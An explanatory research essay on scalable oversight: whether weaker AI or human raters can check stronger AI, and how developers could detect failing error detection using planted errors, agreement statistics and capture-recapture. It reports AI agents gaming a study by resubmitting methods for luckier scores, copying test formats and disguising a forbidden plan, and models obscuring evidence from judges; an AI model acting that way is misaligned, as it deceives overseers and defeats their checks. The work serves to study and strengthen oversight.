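Splitting the assessment into smaller questions, as many oversight methods do, does not remove this problem. Someone still has to combine the answers, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods cannot do this satisfactorily when the uncertainties are related. Some of the smaller questions will also need difficult judgements, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Splitting still helps if people can judge the parts more easily than the whole, but whether they can in alignment research is an open question.

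In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. But an error in a safety assessment might become apparent only after the developer has deployed a dangerous system.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note by a member of the institute's alignment team, describes the trade-off behind this, which is between how direct a test is and how safe it is. Giving a drug to patients is the most direct way to test it but could kill them, while a petri dish test is safe but may not predict the drug's effect on people. Companies can test fairly directly whether an AI system makes money without risking a catastrophe, but there may be no direct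 test of whether a superhuman system is safe.

### Replies to the argument

The best reply is that much alignment research is ordinary science. Joe Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science, and argues that they should do fairly well on similar alignment research, such as experiments on existing models. If so, the plan could make a lot of progress before it depended on judgements that people make badly.

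But that record is partly due to having had time to catch errors. Reviewers of medical papers missed most of the errors planted in them, so science depends on later studies to find much of what reviewers miss. For alignment, this reply works where others can repeat an experiment before anyone relies on the result. It is weaker when researchers use experiments on today's models to make predictions about a more capable one. Carlsmith himself thinks some kinds of alignment research may be especially difficult to evaluate.

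A second reply is to have agents work on failures that researchers can measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten such failures, including deception, flattery and claims that a source does not support. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, and a separate program scored the results. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test the agents never saw. Methods tuned on only one test did not carry over, which supports the worry that a single stand-in measure can mislead.

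The same study tried one small step of the kind the plan requires. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was only slightly stronger. The two models scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability. An automated audit then simulated situations meant to provoke bad behaviour and scored the result. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training.

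This shows that a slightly weaker model can help improve a stronger one where an audit can score the improvement, but not that the weaker model would notice a fault the audit missed. The researchers did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training, and they say their results may not apply to research that is hard to judge. There may be no test for new or rare failures.

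AI systems also did much of the checking in the main experiments. A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the code of agents based on the same model. The researchers later used AI to search all 1,601 attempts for cheating and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, the agent copied the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan. No cheating method became a reported result, but the researchers do not report what share of the cheating their monitoring caught. A monitor with the same internal parameters as the agents may also share their blind spots.

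Another possible reply is that reviewers who know some AI research contains hidden errors, but can't tell which parts, can give all of it less weight. A million AI-written papers might then count only as much as a few thousand careful human ones. The plan would move more slowly, but it would not produce false confidence. This works only if reviewers discount the research enough, and in the example of the ten papers, the right discount depended on noticing that they shared a theory.

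A reader of the note on unsafe tests replied that AI progress has so far been rapid but continuous, and that more frequent releases have narrowed the gap between one model and the next. Narrower gaps help, but not if successive models share the same mistake, and more releases also mean more checks, each of which can fail.

### AI overseers in place of people

The four games measured how well weaker AI models oversee stronger ones, with no human overseers. But the plan begins with people checking the first system, and its later steps may need people to decide whether to trust an AI overseer's verdict. A mistake people make early on carries over to every later step.

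Chatbot Arena ratings can't fill this gap because they rank only models, so nobody can use them to measure how far people are behind a given system. A person's unaided skill also doesn't rise when a company releases a new model, so people don't move along the curves that Engels and colleagues fitted.

People and AI models also fail differently as problems get harder. AI verifiers rejected more correct solutions, whereas the volunteers in the 2024 study of five kinds of task did not become more suspicious. An AI overseer's detection curve might therefore have a different shape from a person's, even if their average accuracy were the same.

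Some experiments have tested human judges, but mostly in a single step. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises studies in which one model argues for an answer and a weaker judge questions it. In the studies with human judges, many errors arose because the model obscured relevant evidence. A person who relied on an AI overseer could face the same problem, since the overseer chooses what to report.

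People might do better than AI overseers in some settings. Engels and colleagues say the hidden faults in the code game were often obvious to humans. But people might do worse on long proofs or in conversations with a persuasive system. The four games don't show whether people's detection falls gradually enough with the capability gap for the first step to succeed, or whether a person working with an AI overseer would do better than either alone.

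## How could overseers tell that detection is failing?

When each generation of AI checks the next, a failed check does the most harm if nobody notices. Developers can easily record possible warning signs, such as how confident raters are, how often they agree, how long they take and how much they reject. None of these requires knowing the right answers, so any of them can look normal while raters approve flawed work. Planting known errors, or having two people review the same work, takes more effort but comes closer to measuring the share of errors that raters catch.

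### Do raters know when they are out of their depth?

Raters' confidence is a useful sign of failing detection only if they are less confident when they are wrong, an ability called metacognitive sensitivity. It differs from calibration, the match between average confidence and average accuracy. Suppose two raters are each right 70% of the time. One always reports 70% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which judgements to doubt. The other reports 100% when right and 90% when wrong. This rater is overconfident, but a developer could discard every label marked 90% and keep only correct ones.

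Experts can be almost as confident on hard cases as on easy ones. In one experiment, 118 American doctors each diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, yet their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. More confident doctors also asked for fewer extra tests, so misplaced confidence could stop a doctor from discovering a mistake.

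In 1999 experiments by the psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger, the weakest quarter of participants scored at about the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves around the 62nd. Dunning and Kruger argued that people who lack a skill are also unable to notice that they lack it, which is now called the Dunning–Kruger effect. If they are right, the raters furthest beyond their competence would be the least likely to say so.

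Critics reply that the pattern can arise without any difference in self-insight. Suppose everyone guesses that they are at the 60th percentile, whatever their ability. The bottom quarter, whose true average is 12.5, overestimates itself by 47.5 points, and the top quarter, whose true average is 87.5, underestimates itself by 27.5.

Dunning defends the effect in The Psychologist, saying that it remains robust after researchers reduce the noise in their measurements. He also cites two studies, each with over 3,500 people, that compared statistical models of how people judge their own performance. The model in which weak performers had less insight fitted slightly better. Critics writing for the British Psychological Society reply that the difference in insight explained only a small part of the classic pattern and was invisible when the researchers divided participants into quarters.

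The critics seem to be right about the size of the effect, but their explanation does not reassure developers. If strong and weak raters give themselves similar ratings, developers can learn little from those ratings about which raters are working beyond their competence.

Using AI may change the pattern. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), participants scored about 3 points above the norm but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. The weakest performers no longer overestimated themselves much more than the others, if at all. If everyone overestimates by a similar amount, a developer could subtract that amount, but only after measuring it on problems with known answers.

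One likely cause of the gap between raters' confidence and accuracy is that AI answers are easy to read. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant, fluent answers weaken the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check, especially in novices. Training a model for human approval makes its errors more convincing, which could widen the gap further.

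Software inspectors have been better at judging their own thoroughness. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, cite research in which the median error of inspectors' estimates was zero. The inspectors were not overconfident as a group, though individual estimates could still have been far too high or too low.

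### Agreement between raters

High agreement among raters can mislead developers who take it as a sign of good labels, because raters also agree when they all miss the same error. If two raters err independently and each catches a share h of flaws, they agree on a flawed answer with probability h² + (1 − h)². That is 76% whether each catches 86% of flaws or 14%.

The table reuses the invented hit rates from the earlier example of a collapse and assumes that the false alarm rate is 10% and half the answers are flawed. It also includes Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

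| Difficulty band | Hit rate | How often two raters agree | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 82% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 0.61 |
| 3 | 86% | 79% | 0.58 |
| 4 | 22% | 74% | 0.03 |
| 5 | 14% | 79% | 0.00 |

The simple agreement rate barely changes when detection collapses, while kappa falls almost to zero. But kappa also depends on how common flaws are. If only 1% of the answers were flawed, kappa would be just 0.06 in band 3, even though the raters would be as good as before. Kappa can also stay high when raters share a bad habit, such as rejecting every answer without references. Raters may also disagree because their standards differ, as when mathematicians disagreed about whether a gap in a calculus proof mattered.

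### Time spent and rejection rates

Rating time is most informative when a check has a minimum duration. A rater who approves a 1,551-word answer after 40 seconds has not read it. But a rater who takes long enough may still miss the error. The reading evaluators in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' study used all their time and still approved more wrong answers after the model's training. Shorter times are ambiguous too, because practice makes raters faster.

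A falling rejection rate can mean that the AI has improved or that its raters are missing more errors. Suppose 20% of answers are flawed, and raters catch 75% of them and wrongly reject 10% of correct answers. They reject 23% of all answers. If the rejection rate then falls to 16.5%, the model may have halved its errors while the raters stayed the same, or the model may be no better and the raters now catch only 42.5% of flaws. A steady rate can also hide failing detection. The volunteers in Zhou and colleagues' 2024 study did not reject more answers as tasks got harder and errors became more common.

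### Do users notice errors on easy tasks?

An AI's failure at something easy is a warning that no range of difficulty is safe, so a developer might hope that people who see one would become wary. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether they do with 577 American adults.

Each participant first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to larger diagrams with branches. The tool made one, three or five errors, all on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants guessed whether each attempt would succeed and then saw a summary of the results.

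Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where they would earn $0.50 for each success. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them.

More errors lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Average bids did not differ significantly between participants who saw errors on easy diagrams ($0.23) and those who saw errors on hard ones ($0.25, p = 0.161). The experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 5 cents, so a large effect is unlikely.

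Even the number of errors had only a modest effect on bids. For someone who cares only about expected money, a bid of $0.27 implies a 54% chance of success and a bid of $0.21 implies 42%. The implied chance fell by 12 percentage points, while the tool's observed success rate fell by 40, from 90% to 50%. But participants wrote their own prompts for the tool, so doubts about their own skill may have lowered all the bids.

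Participants may have been sensible to ignore the difficulty of the failed tasks. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people care about how clearly they can see where a tool fails, as well as whether it fails where they expect. A tool that fails only on the simplest diagrams is odd but predictable, and both error patterns were easy to spot. Two other results suggest that some participants did react to difficulty. Errors on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones did. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five errors bid less if the errors were on easy diagrams. The second result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs replication.

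The experiment also showed participants how often the tool had failed, information that raters lack. The results therefore show how people react to errors they know about, whereas raters who miss errors have no chance to become suspicious.

### Fictitious threats in airport baggage

Airports measure detection directly through threat image projection, in which software inserts stored X-ray pictures of guns, knives and bombs into passengers' bag images, usually 1% to 4% of them. When a screener presses a button to report a suspected threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was fictitious. If it was, the screener checks the image again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a set level. The method also makes threats less rare, which should reduce the tendency to miss rare targets.

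In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million such insertions, seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, to find how many it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' hit rates that reflects real differences rather than luck. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for a rough indication, took 93 insertions per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last.

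The measure got worse as the screeners' scores rose, because an average hit rate of about 90% left little room for differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognise the stored pictures. They advise replacing the easiest pictures when average hit rates approach 90%. A developer whose raters catch nearly every planted error should likewise suspect that the errors are too easy.

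The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of these, a lower rate than for the fictitious threats. Those who did better on the fictitious threats also did better on the real items. A screener one standard deviation above average on the fictitious threats had about 1.5 times the odds of finding a real item as an average screener, which would raise a hit rate of 79% to about 85%.

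The covert tests provide rare data on detection at different levels of difficulty, because staff graded each test as one of three levels of complexity. Under the researchers' model, an average screener at one of the checkpoints would catch a gun about 82% of the time at the lowest level, 61% at the middle one and 35% at the highest. This decline looks gradual, but staff reviewed the difficulty after each test, when they already knew the result, so they may have graded missed items as harder. An average over hundreds of screeners could also hide sudden drops in individuals' detection.

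The system also recorded no usable false alarm rate. Developers can measure one by mixing the planted errors with outputs they know to be correct.

### How many planted errors are enough?

To compare the hit rate in two periods, a developer needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

planted errors in each, where p₁ and p₂ are the hit rates before and after the fall. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, a 5% chance of a false warning when nothing has changed. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of noticing a fall that is real. The last column of the table assumes that 2.9% of outputs contain a planted error, the rate of insertions at the airport.

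| Hit rate falls from 80% to | Planted errors per period | Outputs reviewed per period |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 80 | about 2,800 |
| 70% | about 290 | about 10,000 |
| 75% | about 1,090 | about 38,000 |

Revealing a fall in detection half as large takes roughly four times as many planted errors. The average screener at the airport saw 345 insertions per half-year, enough to reveal a fall of about 9 points from 80% but not one of 5 points. With only 80 planted errors, failing to find a significant fall is therefore weak evidence that detection is stable. Pooling raters' results gives a large enough sample to judge the group, but hides which raters have stopped detecting errors.

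### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Leike's worry that planted flaws may be too easy to find also applies to airport screening. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners judged about a third of the projected images unrealistic. Covert tests help because nothing marks them as tests. Screeners who see threats only as projections may also come to assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it has inserted nothing, and covert tests counter that habit.

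A set of planted errors can also go out of date. In the earlier filtering example, removing the rejected answers lowered raters' hit rate on the model's real errors from 50% to 18%. If the developer kept planting the original mix of errors, raters would still catch 50% of those, and the monitoring would show no change.

One remedy is to plant real errors that people have made. Briand and colleagues used data from inspectors at NASA who read specifications for satellite software. The organisers had put back defects that were found later in the software's development. Developers of AI systems could similarly reuse errors that raters approved and users later reported, and update the set after each round of training. Such a set still leaves out errors that nobody has found, which may be the hardest to detect.

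The planted errors should also be as hard to detect as the real ones. For baggage screening, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large set of representative items and considering each item's angle, what covers it and how cluttered the bag is. For AI outputs, the equivalents might be how subtle the error is, how long the answer is and whether the rater has to combine distant parts of the text to find the error.

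### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Overseers can estimate how many errors two independent reviewers both missed, without planting any errors. Biologists developed the method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations by marking some animals, releasing them and counting how many appear in a second catch. Researchers have applied it to software inspection since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

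Suppose one reviewer finds 10 errors and the other finds 8, with 4 in common. The second reviewer found 4 of the first reviewer's 10, or 40%. If the second reviewer finds 40% of all errors, then those 8 are 40% of a total of 20. In general, the estimated total is

(errors found by A × errors found by B) / errors found by both

Together the reviewers found 14 different errors (10 + 8 − 4), so an estimated 6 remain unseen.

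Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer a range to a single figure because such small numbers leave a lot of uncertainty. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimate in this example to about 19, with a 95% range extending to about 27. The number of unseen errors could plausibly be anywhere from none to 13.

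The method also assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. If the document contained another ten errors that neither reviewer could see, the estimate would still be 20, but the true total would be 30. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, measured this bias by simulating inspections of documents with 30 errors. In the case shown below, each inspector had a 72% chance of finding an easy error and an 8% chance of finding a hard one.

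| Errors that are hard for both inspectors | Errors the pair found, on average | Estimated total | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 29 | 3% |
| A third | 20 | 21 | 30% |
| Two thirds | 12 | 13 | 57% |

In every row, the pair would conclude that it had found more than 90% of the errors, but in the last row it had found about 41%. The estimate is therefore least reliable when it is needed most, as more and more errors become invisible to everyone. When all 30 errors were hard, the two inspectors had no findings in common in 81% of the simulated inspections. The formula could not give an estimate in those cases, but the lack of overlap would at least be a visible warning.

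Dependence between reviewers can distort the estimate in either direction. If they share notes or habits, they find more of the same faults and the estimate is too low. If they look for different things, it's too high. Suppose a person good at spotting manipulation finds 10 faults in a set of transcripts, an AI reviewer good at spotting suspicious links finds 8, and only one fault is found by both. The formula would estimate 80 faults.

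More reviewers make the estimates more accurate. With data from the NASA inspectors, Briand and colleagues found that the estimates were generally too low, and that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method typically came within 20% of the true number, which was their standard for accuracy. First Proof, with two or three referees per solution, would have too few.

### Where to look for each shape

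If detection declines gradually, past results help to predict future ones. In the invented gradual series, a straight line through the first three hit rates correctly predicts the next two. In the collapsing series, a line fitted the same way predicts 84% and 82%, but the true figures are 22% and 14%.

A developer therefore has to look for a collapse by planting errors in tasks harder than any that raters now handle. These tests need far fewer errors than tests for a gradual decline. A dozen planted errors in each band would usually reveal a fall in detection from 86% to 22%, whereas a fall from 75% to 60% takes about 150 in each. Choosing the right tasks is the hard part. If raters pass at one level and fail at a much harder one, the developer can test halfway between them, then keep halving the gap until the limit is clear. Because so few errors are needed, the developer can test each rater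 separately, which avoids averages that smooth out individual drops.

To tell whether detection is failing, the developer needs harder tasks with known answers, such as solved research problems, and solutions written by the newest model. An older model's solutions may contain cruder errors, so raters may catch them on tasks where they will miss the new model's errors.

If the way detection declines depends on the domain, the developer has to repeat the tests in each one. Monitoring five domains at three levels of difficulty, with 80 planted errors at each level in each domain, takes 1,200 errors per period. At 15 minutes each, that is 300 hours of raters' time, and adding an equal number of correct outputs to measure false alarms doubles it. With 15 separate comparisons at 5% significance, there is a 54% chance of at least one false warning per period even if nothing has changed. Repeating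 the test with fresh errors whenever a warning appears would remove most of these false warnings.

On questions that nobody can verify, such as whether a future AI system is safe, a developer can still insert a known mistake into an assessment and see whether reviewers notice. But nobody knows which unaltered assessments are correct, so the developer can't measure the false alarm rate.
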